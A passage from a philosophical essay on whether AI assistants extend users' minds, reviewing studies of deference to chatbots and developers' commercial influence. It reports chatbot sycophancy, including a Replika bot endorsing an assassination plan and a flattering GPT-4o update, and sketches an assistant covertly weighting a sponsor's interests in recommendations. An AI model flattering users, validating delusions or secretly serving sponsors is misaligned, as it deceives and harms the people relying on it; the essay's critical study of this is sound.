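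The example is persuasive, but the removal test does little to distinguish what is part of the translator's mind from what isn't. A power cut would also end everything the program does for her, but the power station isn't part of her mind. The distinction therefore depends almost entirely on how closely she and the program are coupled, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that it is sometimes blurry.

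They also call the system's lack of autonomy "crucial" to seeing it as an extension rather than a collaborator. This is harder to defend now that an AI agent can translate a chapter, compare it with earlier ones and revise it without further instructions. If the ability to work alone disqualified a system, Mara's assistant would not count as an extension even in (a), when it only fetches her notes, because it is capable of (c). Hernández-Orallo and Vold can't consistently accept that, since they allow that a parent can extend a child, and parents are autonomous. The condition makes more sense if it concerns how independently the system works on the task at hand.

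In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) ask how extenders affect moral responsibility. On the account they adopt, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, consider what she morally ought to do, and act on her conclusion. They imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. With a helmet that interprets faces and voices, he can take people's feelings into account, and he becomes responsible for how he treats them. They also imagine Reko, who lets an AI assistant plan his days until he feels that his choices come from the app.

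Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to count Riku's helmet as part of a moral agent, but to describe Reko as a moral agent whom the app hinders. They defend the difference by separating a person's cognitive system, which may include either device, from the person's agency, which includes only what gives them the capacities of a moral agent. This is a reasonable way to decide what to blame someone for, but it would be a poor way to decide what their mind consists of, because the helmet would stop being part of Riku's mind as soon as it began to misclassify anger as amusement, whereas Otto's failing memory is still his memory.

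### A word for what you meant

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) opens with a conversation at a conference. You are telling colleagues that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but you can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", which is the word you wanted, and you finish your sentence with it. You already held the opinion and chose to accept the word, but your colleague came up with it.

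An AI system could take the colleague's role. When Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT the unfinished sentence, it continued with "dense and abstract for some readers", which is close to "abstruse" but more cautious. They expect that a model tuned on the speaker's papers and messages could produce "abstruse" itself.

They coin the word "midtended" for what lies between intended, or produced from within, and extended. Midtention involves a person, a system that generates material, and a product such as a text. It occurs when the system's contributions become a constitutive part of the person's intentional making of the product, and she keeps some sense of being its author. They argue that theories of extended cognition don't cover this well because those theories assume that only the person contributes anything with a purpose. They also reject the view that the person and the system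 are two agents thinking together, since they deny that current AI is an autonomous agent. They say that its output has a purposeful structure that comes from human training data and human ratings, much as road signs direct traffic without intending anything.

They grade cases on two dimensions. Depth is the size of the pieces that the person and the system exchange, and width is how much context the system draws on. For writing, the levels are roughly these:

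| Level | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A finished text | The last word typed |
| 1 | A sentence or paragraph | The previous sentence |
| 2 | A word | The whole text in progress |
| 3 | A letter | Related documents and notes |
| 4 | The body, as with a prosthesis | Everything the person has written or read |
| 5 | Activity in the brain | |

Exchanges at depths 0 and 1 count as conversation, even if the other party is a chatbot. Midtention begins at depth 2, the level of words, which is where the "abstruse" example belongs. Midtention doesn't require AI, since the colleague at the conference and the members of a jazz band can also contribute to another person's intentions in this way. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that their width scale is idealised, because it assumes the system uses its context accurately.

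The scales are useful, but the definition doesn't specify when the system's contributions "become constitutive" of what the person does, which is the point in dispute. The person's sense of authorship can't settle it either. In another of the paper's examples, a diner hesitates over the wine list, and the AI in her smart glasses whispers the name of a white wine that someone has paid to promote. She might order it happily, though two other wines would have suited her just as well. "Abstruse" gave the speaker a word for an opinion he already had, while the whisper settled what the diner wanted. Both cases can meet the definition, but the program contributed much more to the diner's thinking than to the speaker's.

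### Before deliberation begins

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding System 0, the AI that processes information before it reaches the other two. Giuseppe Riva, one of the team, says in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* that AI gives our decision making a simplified version of the world, customised to our needs.

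*Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI summaries in Google's search results. A summary saves the user from searching websites and deciding which ones matter, and so also determines much of what she will have to think about. Mara's assistant does the same when it picks passages from her notes.

Newspaper editors also select what people think about. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that AI, unlike a newspaper, continually adjusts to each user's behaviour, and that this two-way exchange and the trust that comes with it help make AI an extension of the mind. But a private secretary who sorts her employer's post also learns what he wants to see, and this doesn't make her part of him. Personalisation shows how strong the influence may be.

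It is also unclear what sort of thing System 0 is. The 2024 paper describes it both as a psychological system and as the outsourcing of cognitive tasks. *System 0* (Chiriatti, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) calls it a cognitive extension but also says that AI systems are becoming "active cognitive partners". *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) refers to "person-plus-technology partnerships". Each description could fit a different task, just as Nell could be both her husband's partner and part of his memory for names. But System 0 is spread across all the AI systems a person uses, and its boundary shifts with the device, the model and the person's skill, so the concept gives little help in deciding which description fits which task.

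### A tool that seems to be somebody

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that a chatbot can be a cognitive artifact, a tool that someone thinks with, and also seem like another person. She treats thinking as spread across people and things to varying degrees, so she doesn't need a sharp boundary between what is part of a mind and what supports it.

The tool's role is clearest in Osler's version of Otto, who asks a chatbot with a record of their past conversations to remind him of his favourite places in New York. The chatbot includes a museum that doesn't exist, and Otto walks around Manhattan looking for it. In Osler's view, the mistake is in Otto's remembering as well as in the information he received.

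Her main example is the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had been discussing the plan with Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on the app Replika. He believed he was a type of assassin from the *Star Wars* films. Sarai replied that his plan was very wise and that he was well trained. When he asked whether it still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, it said yes. After his arrest he was assessed as psychotic, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

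A journal could have helped Chail store and develop his plan, but it couldn't have approved of the plan. People rely on others to confirm that what they see and believe is real, and Osler thinks Sarai seemed to give Chail this confirmation. A human friend might have shown alarm. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy and often have only the user's account to go on. Osler describes asking Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts the story and offers advice.

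Sarai could have seemed like someone else to Chail while also doing some of his planning. The two roles seem to conflict because approval is reassuring only if it comes from someone else, and replies that Chail experienced as his own thoughts would have confirmed nothing. But how a thing seems to its user doesn't settle whether it is part of his mind, as Smart and colleagues argued about tools that go unnoticed.

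The chat records show that Sarai encouraged Chail, but not that he would have stayed at home without that encouragement. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions, and Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement may have helped lead Chail to act on his. She calls this speculative, and one case can't establish it, particularly when we know about the conversations because he acted. The records also don't show that part of the delusion was in the chatbot, since we would call a human friend who encouraged him in the same words an accomplice.

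Osler also discusses Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness and reported that conversations with ChatGPT led him to believe he was trapped in a simulated world. His report suggests that people who aren't already ill may also be at risk, though it is again a single case. Osler accepts that readers who reject distributed cognition can still learn from her analysis. That seems right, since a chatbot's apparent companionship explains much of what is disturbing about these cases, wherever we locate the delusion.

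### The same assistant ten minutes later

Osler notes that talking to ChatGPT about one's day is more likely to feel like dealing with a person than asking it for computer code. The translation program could likewise be an extender or an outside service, depending on how someone used it. Such cases suggest that we can say only whether a system is doing part of a person's thinking in a particular use, not whether it is part of her mind.

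Suppose the assistant supplies the word "means-tested" while Mara is searching for it. Five minutes later, she asks whether her argument holds, and she considers the objection it raises. Five minutes after that, she sends it to read about buses in Finland. On this use-dependent view, the same model first does a little of her thinking, then advises her, and then works outside her mind altogether.

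One objection is that parts of a mind don't come and go like this, since Inga's memory is still hers when she isn't using it. This is a good objection for standing beliefs, and it is why Clark and Chalmers required constant use. It is weaker for processes, because the Tetris button is part of a player's thinking only during the game. So the view works well for (b) but needs a supplement in (a). For Mara to believe something in her notes even while her laptop is shut, the assistant has to be dependable for months, and what she does with it this morning can't guarantee that.

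Her three uses come out as follows:

| | (a) Finding her notes | (b) Suggesting sentences | (c) Researching for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extender? | Yes, if she searches back and forth with it | Yes | No, she has outsourced the job |
| Midtended? | No, she receives whole passages | Yes for a word, no for a whole sentence | No |
| System 0? | Largely | Yes | Largely |
| Use-dependent view | Part of her remembering, if she can rely on it over time | Part of her thinking while she steers it, an adviser when she stops to weigh a suggestion | An outside source |

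The concept of midtended cognition divides (b) into accepting a missing word and accepting a complete sentence. Mara might not notice the difference, because the same keystroke accepts both. She usually knows what she means when she lacks a word, but a complete sentence may also supply the meaning. If she accepts one sentence after another without reading them, she isn't directing the writing at all.

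System 0 applies to all three uses, so it does little to distinguish them. It also conflicts with the idea of an AI extender when applied to (c). Google's summaries are a small version of (c), in which software searches, selects and reports back. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues count these summaries as System 0, and therefore as an extension of the mind, whereas Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call it outsourcing to hand over the whole search. Outsourcing describes (c) better, since Mara has no contact with the work for an hour.

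### New explanations or new names?

A sceptic could say that these positions only restate the problem. To apply them, we have to know when a system is "coupled", "integrated" or "constitutive", and anyone who knew that could already say whether it was part of the mind. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who make the related point that the big open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether we call a device part of a person or only a cause of her thoughts.

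Defenders of an intermediate position can reply that the part and partner models both misdescribe what happens. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that on the ordinary extension model, everything purposeful in a text comes from the writer, while on a social model, she is dealing with another agent, with whom she could negotiate. In midtended cognition, a sentence can have two sources even though only one agent is involved. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object to treating AI as something people consult, because it has often filtered the options before anyone asks a question.

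They also list findings that they think rival accounts can't easily explain. Dahmani and Bohbot found that habitual users of satellite navigation are worse at finding their way without it. Vicente and Matute gave people a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI, and the participants kept making the AI's mistakes after they no longer had its help.

These findings support extension less than they seem to. A woman whose husband always drives may also get lost without him, and that wouldn't make him part of her mind. The persistence of the bias is even evidence against extension, because a bias that remains after people stop using the AI is in their own heads, like the vocabulary they pick up from ChatGPT. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's terms, people have internalised it.

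The defenders' reply about sources and timing is stronger. The size of a contribution and whether it arrives before the user has formed a view could both affect whether she questions it, and neither plain model gives us a reason to consider them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of writers the same slanted sentence, one group a word at a time as they type and the other all at once in a side panel. If the first group adopted the slant more often, depth would have predicted a difference that "part" and "partner" don't. Someone who thinks AI only ever influences its users could also accept that result, and would learn from it which kind of influence to watch for.

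## Do people treat AI output as their own thought or as someone else's?

Whether Mara's assistant is more like her own thinking or more like an adviser depends partly on what she does with its output. She might check it, accept it without thinking, or forget within a week that it wasn't hers. Psychologists have begun to measure how often people do each, mostly with short tasks and older models.

### Following wrong advice

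Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. For each puzzle, people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

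The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny.

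The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot got more than half of the answers wrong, so many of those who followed wrong advice would probably have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles where people never consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference to those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did consult it, which is still a large effect.

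It is less clear how carefully people checked the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer, whether that person read the explanation carefully and found it convincing or copied the answer without reading further. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and people who did better on a reasoning test followed it less often. Neither result shows how carefully people checked, since someone can examine the advice closely and still miss the mistake.

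The third experiment, with 450 people online, gives better evidence on whether people can be more careful. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the money and the feedback came together, we can't tell which helped. Even with both, people followed wrong advice more than half the time. The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got more answers wrong, but the time limit did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

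Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. Their main measures, which track whether people follow the AI's advice, don't test this, because people also follow a trusted doctor's advice without thinking it is their own. Researchers have to ask people where an idea came from to find out whether they mistake the AI's contribution for theirs.

### Remembering whose idea it was

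In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people in Britain and the United States each wrote 40 short ideas about practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans. They then wrote a sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they had to copy text from a chatbot, which they could shorten but not otherwise change. Some items therefore combined an AI's idea with a person's sentence, or the reverse.

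About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 that were new to them. Few had guessed that the study was about memory. Whenever they recognised a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. The study reports how often they were right, from which one can work out how often they claimed something as their own:

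| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Called the idea their own | Called the sentence their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| AI | AI | 20.7% | 10.8% |

People claimed the AI's ideas as their own 62.3% of the time when they had written the sentence themselves, almost as often as they claimed their own ideas when the AI had written the sentence. They seem to have often inferred where an idea came from by its wording, and 58.2% of them mentioned style as a clue.

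A further analysis by Zindulka and colleagues separates remembering from guessing. When people recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea only 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had forgotten the source, they guessed slightly more often that the idea was their own (57%) and that the sentence was the AI's (60%). These are rough averages, because the analysis treats ideas and sentences separately even though people's answers about the two were linked. Still, they suggest that most errors come from forgetting, with only a mild tendency to take credit. People also weren't aware of how much they had forgotten. When either the idea or the sentence came from the AI and the other from themselves, they rated their confidence about the idea's source at around 80 out of 100, and this was not reliably higher when they were right than when they were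 wrong.

The study by Zindulka and colleagues has no group that worked with a human partner, so it can't show that people confuse their own ideas with an AI's more than with another person's. The paper cites older research by Landau and Marsh, who had people alternate between solving word puzzles and copying material from the experimenter. Those people later misattributed much of it. At the end of the Zindulka study, participants saw only the sentences, which may have made it harder to remember where the ideas came from. Copying from a chatbot in a side panel is also more memorable than accepting a suggestion with one keystroke, as Mara does in (b), so she might make more mistakes than they did.

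However, Draxler and colleagues found that people feel little ownership of text that an AI generated for them, although they don't publicly name the AI as its author. This finding and Zindulka and colleagues' could both be right if people know at first that the words aren't theirs and later forget. A study could test this by asking the same people whose words they were, first on the day the text was generated and again a week later.

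### Taking credit for the AI's performance

Even before chatbots existed, people had trouble separating their own knowledge from what they could look up. *Doom Researching* cites Fisher, Goddu and Keil's finding that searching the internet can make people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own, so they overestimate what they know without it. The paper also cites research in which people did better with AI but overestimated their own performance.

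*Doom Researching* has no data of its own, but it predicts that fluent explanations will increase how much people think they know faster than how much they actually know. It also allows that an answer could make a reader feel less well informed, for example by mentioning a rival theory she had never heard of. Which effect is greater may depend on whether she already thinks she understands the subject.

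The first experiment by Shaw and Nave offers a partial test. People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's advice was wrong. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the good advice helped more than the bad advice hurt. Averaging the puzzles with good advice and those with bad advice, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, compared with 46% for the others. Both groups were overconfident, and the chatbot made this somewhat worse because it raised confidence by about 12 points and accuracy by only about 5.

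These ratings don't show whose ability people were confident in. A traveller who asks a guide for directions may be very sure of the route without overrating her own sense of direction. A better test would be to have people predict how well they'd do on a new set of puzzles without the chatbot, then compare their predictions with their scores.

People may also defer to AI for the opposite reason, because they doubt their own ability. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises research suggesting that people think less critically when they have little confidence in their own ability in a subject, or a lot of confidence in the AI. Someone who accepts an answer because she thinks she is bad at arithmetic isn't crediting herself with that answer.

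Survey results can be more favourable. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026) surveyed 421 Chinese undergraduates for *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* and found that those who used AI more also reported better critical thinking. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation above average rated their skills about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. But the students rated themselves, so the same pattern would appear if AI made people overestimate their abilities. The association also disappeared once the analysis controlled for how well students said they could judge and use an AI's feedback, so heavy use by itself may do little.

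Yan and colleagues describe a randomised study that measured university students' behaviour as they wrote essays with help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. The two groups' essays were about equally good, but the students who used ChatGPT monitored and adjusted their own work much less. Since both groups had outside help, this suggests that people may supervise their own thinking less with an AI than with a person.

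### Tool or employee?

Presenting an AI clearly as somebody else might help people keep track of what it contributed, and some companies already present AI this way. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. They found that 31% said their leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its org charts.

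The researchers then asked managers to review job descriptions or budgets with errors in them. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers were told they came from an AI tool, some from a human employee, and some from an AI employee. Success magazine reports that there were 813 usable responses and that the human was called Alex and the AI Alex-3.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes across the full sample, but they did make a difference among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, managers who read "AI employee" caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who read "AI tool", a relative drop of about 16%. They asked for an additional review more often, by 22 points, and assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

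Fortune (2026) reports that managers found fewer errors in documents attributed to an AI employee, but the preliminary draft of the study supports this only for managers at companies with AI on the organizational chart. If this group makes up 23% of the usable responses, it contains fewer than 200 people, split among three labels. The managers also weren't randomly assigned to these companies, which tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so something else about the companies or their managers could explain why the label mattered there.

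If the result holds up, it goes against the idea that people are more careful with work they regard as someone else's. In an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests that the employee label makes managers feel they are delegating. A manager who drafts something with ChatGPT has a reason to check it because she knows her own name is on it. But the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps managers are used to the mistakes human colleagues make and to their own duties when reviewing a colleague's work, but have no such habits for Alex-3.

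The survey also found that managers whose leaders describe AI as if it were an employee were more eager to adopt it but had less trust in how it would be used. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that calling an AI a colleague doesn't necessarily make people trust it as one.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* that people take more responsibility themselves when they work with an AI than when they work with another human. Both this and the shift in responsibility could be true, though they sound like opposites. A manager might blame herself less for an AI employee's mistake than for an AI tool's, but still more than for a human colleague's.

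### Whose thought it is and whose it seems to be

Treating an AI's idea as one's own doesn't make the AI part of one's mind. In the memory study, people also made the reverse error, crediting the AI with their own ideas about a third of the time when it had only supplied the wording. That doesn't mean the ideas were in the chatbot's mind. Similarly, a chatbot doesn't become part of someone's mind because she forgets what it told her, just as a colleague doesn't when she mistakes his joke for her own.

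The findings are more directly relevant to the trust conditions, which are partly about how people behave. If automatic endorsement requires only that people accept the output, however unwisely, many of Shaw and Nave's participants came close to meeting it. But participants didn't use the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, whereas Otto rarely acts without his notebook. Seven puzzles are too few to show what a person does after months with an assistant, so we can't tell from this evidence whether Mara meets the condition of constant use.

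Past endorsement requires that Mara accepted a claim earlier, not that she thought of it. If she considered an argument from the assistant, agreed with it and wrote it down, she meets the condition even if she later forgets where it came from. She doesn't meet it if she accepted a sentence by reflex, even if she is sure a week later that the opinion was always hers. A memory test can't distinguish these cases, because it measures whether people remember who produced an idea, not whether they considered it.

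Memory errors matter more for the caution that a separate adviser calls for, because Mara can't ask whether a source is reliable if she has forgotten that there was one. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people may trust a document too much when they misremember an AI's text as their own. Taking responsibility for a text may instead lead people to check it more carefully, if Wiles is right about why managers check what they draft with a tool. So Mara could know which lines of the briefing she didn't write, but still think of it as hers because her name is on it, and check every line.

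Suppose that in (b) the assistant suggests an argument against fare caps, and Mara likes it and puts it in her own words. By the following spring she may well believe that she thought of it. In (a) the assistant finds the passage and correctly presents it as her conclusion. But if she then asks for the assistant's view and gets the same argument back, she may take this as independent support, even though the argument originally came from the assistant. Zindulka and colleagues recommend recording where ideas came from as well as wording. With such a record in her notes, Mara would know that the argument had come from the assistant both times.

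## Can an assistant that serves its developer's interests be part of the user's mind?

Suppose the company that made Otto's notebook can rewrite his entries. It sells the notebooks cheaply and earns the rest of its money from museums that want more visitors. One night it replaces the address on 53rd Street with a paying gallery's address, and the next day Otto walks to the gallery.

The new address meets every trust condition except past endorsement. Clark's shorter list omits that condition, so by that list the address is one of Otto's beliefs, even though the company supplied it while he slept and charged someone else for doing so.

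Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, yet her memories are still part of her mind. By the same reasoning, Otto's other entries can be part of his mind even though the company could have changed them, because it didn't. But surgeons don't have a permanent connection to Inga's brain, or customers who would pay them to use that connection.

### Changes the user didn't make

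The developer of Mara's assistant can replace its model and set rules that outrank her instructions. These powers don't have to work against her, and an update may simply correct errors. But without editing her notes, the company can change what the assistant helps her remember. If a new model ranks her pages differently, she may see last spring's conclusion on Monday, before the update, and the page that qualifies it on Tuesday.

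Training on approval is a different kind of problem, because users tend to like the result. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The equivalent for Otto would be a notebook whose maker fills it with flattering entries because they sell more notebooks. He would read that everyone had enjoyed his company at lunch, whether or not they had. He would probably prefer this notebook to his old one, and he would be slower to complain than if an entry had led him to the wrong museum.

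### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion by the end of August.

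OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the company's policy. Ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. They are labeled and kept separate from the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence it. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and ads are not allowed near topics like health or politics. For Otto, this would be like finding an advertisement in his notebook on the page facing the museum's address. The entry would still be what he wrote, but a company would have read it to choose the advertisement.

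In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers have stayed independent, because people who can't see how an assistant reaches its answers would probably keep trusting it if those answers changed slightly.

In September, OpenAI also began testing sponsored agents, which are chatbots that talk to users on behalf of a business. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that these agents are labeled and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Businesses in some sectors can now also publish such an agent for free. An OpenAI executive quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* said the agent behind the free and paid versions should be the same. If so, Mara can't tell whose side an agent is on from whether the business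 has paid, since it speaks for the business either way.

In March, Google said that people who connected AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, to apps such as Gmail would see no ads for the time being. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* reports that Google has since begun testing ads for them. Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*, describes the change as letting Gmail data shape ads. Google describes it more narrowly, saying that it won't base ads directly on anyone's inbox but may use the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search already draws from it.

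Google also plans to put sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*, which would bring advertising closer to the advice. AdExchanger's *Google’s AI Ad Losses Are Meta’s Gain* reports that Microsoft has begun placing ads above the answers in Bing's AI Mode.

Anthropic has taken the opposite course. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promises to keep Claude free of ads because it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Besides sponsored links, the promise rules out advertisers' influence on Claude's replies and product placements that nobody asked for, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that notebooks have no ads in them and that Claude should work the same way.

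The comparison is only partly right. Nobody can put ads in a paper notebook after Otto has bought it, but Anthropic could put them in Claude and has decided not to. Its promise rules out advertisers paying to have an entry rewritten, but the company could still rewrite one itself. Like every developer, Anthropic also has commercial interests, including keeping its subscribers.

### Choosing a hotel

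Mara has to attend a conference on rural transport, and she asks an assistant to recommend a hotel. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the assistant gives each hotel this score and names the one that scores highest:

score = *w* × value to the user + (1 − *w*) × value to the sponsor

The weight *w* is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 1, only Mara's interests count. Two hotels are available:

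| | Value to Mara | Value to the sponsor | Score if *w* = 0.9 | Score if *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 8 | 1 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Hotel B | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The assistant recommends Hotel A when *w* is 0.9 and Hotel B when *w* is 0.7. Hotel A is better for Mara by 1 point and Hotel B is better for the sponsor by 4, so B wins when 4 × (1 − *w*) is greater than *w*, which happens when *w* is below 0.8. At 0.8, both hotels score 6.6.

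Mara sees only the name of a hotel. If it is B, she will have a pleasant stay and no reason to suspect that another hotel would have been slightly better. The assistant would choose a worse hotel only if it gave the sponsor more weight. If B were worth only 5 to her, for example, *w* would have to fall below about 0.57. A small weight on the sponsor's interests therefore changes mainly close decisions, in which Mara loses least each time and is least likely to notice. The losses could still add up over a few hundred decisions.

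The example doesn't describe ChatGPT as OpenAI says it works. OpenAI's stated policy is to keep ads outside ChatGPT's answers, which amounts to a weight of 1 for those answers. The weight could be lower even without an advertiser. A developer that owned a booking service could produce the same result by favouring hotels that use it.

People may not be good at catching such a slant. Those who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot usually followed its wrong answers, although a careful person could have worked out the right ones in a minute. Mara could check the hotel only by comparing hotels herself, the work she wanted to avoid.

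### Scaffolding that works against its user

*Hostile Scaffolding*, by Timms and Spurrett, defines scaffolding as any external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. This is broader than the usual idea of a support, because it includes structures that do part of the thinking and structures that don't help. Scaffolding is hostile if it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves someone else's. The main examples come from the casino industry, which has long experience building things that work against the people who rely on them.

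For a structure to be hostile, the person who benefits must also have influenced it or its placement. Suppose a time-management app is so absorbing that its user neglects her work and loses out to a competitor. The app would be hostile if the competitor had recommended it hoping for this result, but the competitor's gain alone doesn't make it hostile. By this standard, a model that is too cautious for Mara's purposes isn't hostile, since nobody benefits from the caution. Flattery that a developer trained into a model to keep people coming back would be hostile if it harmed them.

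The hotel case is harder to classify. Timms and Spurrett suggest two ways of identifying a person's interests. One is to look at whether the task succeeded. By that standard, an assistant that was supposed to find the best hotel has failed if it recommends B. The other is to consider the person's interests overall. If Mara would have ended up in a hotel worth 5 to her by searching alone, she is better off with the assistant even though it didn't recommend the best hotel. The same recommendation can then count as hostile or benign, depending on the standard. This ambiguity is awkward for the definition, but it reflects how many free services treat their users.

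In the casino, the task is to decide whether to keep betting, because that is where the player's interests differ from the house's. Early slot machines helped her somewhat with this decision, because she could see how many symbols were on each reel and could learn the real odds if she watched long enough. In later machines, a random number generator determines the result and the reels only display it. A technique called virtual reel mapping then makes the odds worse than they look.

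Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. The chance of three jackpot symbols appears to be 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000. But the generator picks from 60 numbers for each reel, and only one matches the jackpot symbol, so the real chance is 1 in 216,000. Most of the other numbers match positions that pay little or nothing. Designers can also make the display show more near misses, although a player who seems to have come close is no nearer to winning.

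Casinos also track how much a player bets each time, how fast she presses the buttons and when she takes breaks. In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned a system that estimated how much a player could lose before she would want to stop, which it called her "pain point". Shortly before she reached it, an employee known as a Luck Ambassador would bring her a voucher. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less disruptive methods, such as adding credit directly to the machine.

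Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding shallow when it only supplies cues, as a road sign does, and deep when much of the processing takes place outside the person. They regard casinos' player tracking as deep hostile scaffolding. It is hostile, but the player doesn't use it to decide whether to keep gambling. The casino uses it on her, much as a good poker opponent studies her face, and a system can process a great deal of information about someone without being part of her thinking. Timms and Spurrett say that their subject is scaffolding rather than the boundaries of minds.

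A slot machine's reels are a better model for Mara's assistant, because the player relies on them to judge her chances. The reels reflected the odds for long enough that people learned to read them, and then designers changed the machines so that they no longer did. An assistant's recommendations could become misleading in the same way if its developer sold influence over them after users had stopped checking.

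The philosopher Kim Sterelny has doubted that hostile scaffolding is a serious danger. According to Timms and Spurrett, he argues that shared resources are reliable because people share them, and that exploiting someone in this way would usually cost more than it brought in. The first reason works for a road sign, since a false one misleads everybody and someone soon reports it, but it is much weaker for an assistant that gives Mara a recommendation nobody else sees. The second depends on how much it costs to reach her, and a company that has already built an assistant for a billion people can change a weight for very little money.

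### Not part of her mind, or a bad part of it?

One response to the hotel example is that the assistant can't be part of Mara's mind because it also works for a sponsor. On this view, any part of her mind has to work for her, and an assistant with a sponsor is at best an adviser on commission. The objection is to who profits from the assistant's trained tendencies, which don't by themselves keep it out of her mind. Lyre's account of Cindy and Bert would support this objection, because it makes extension depend on the other party's intentions.

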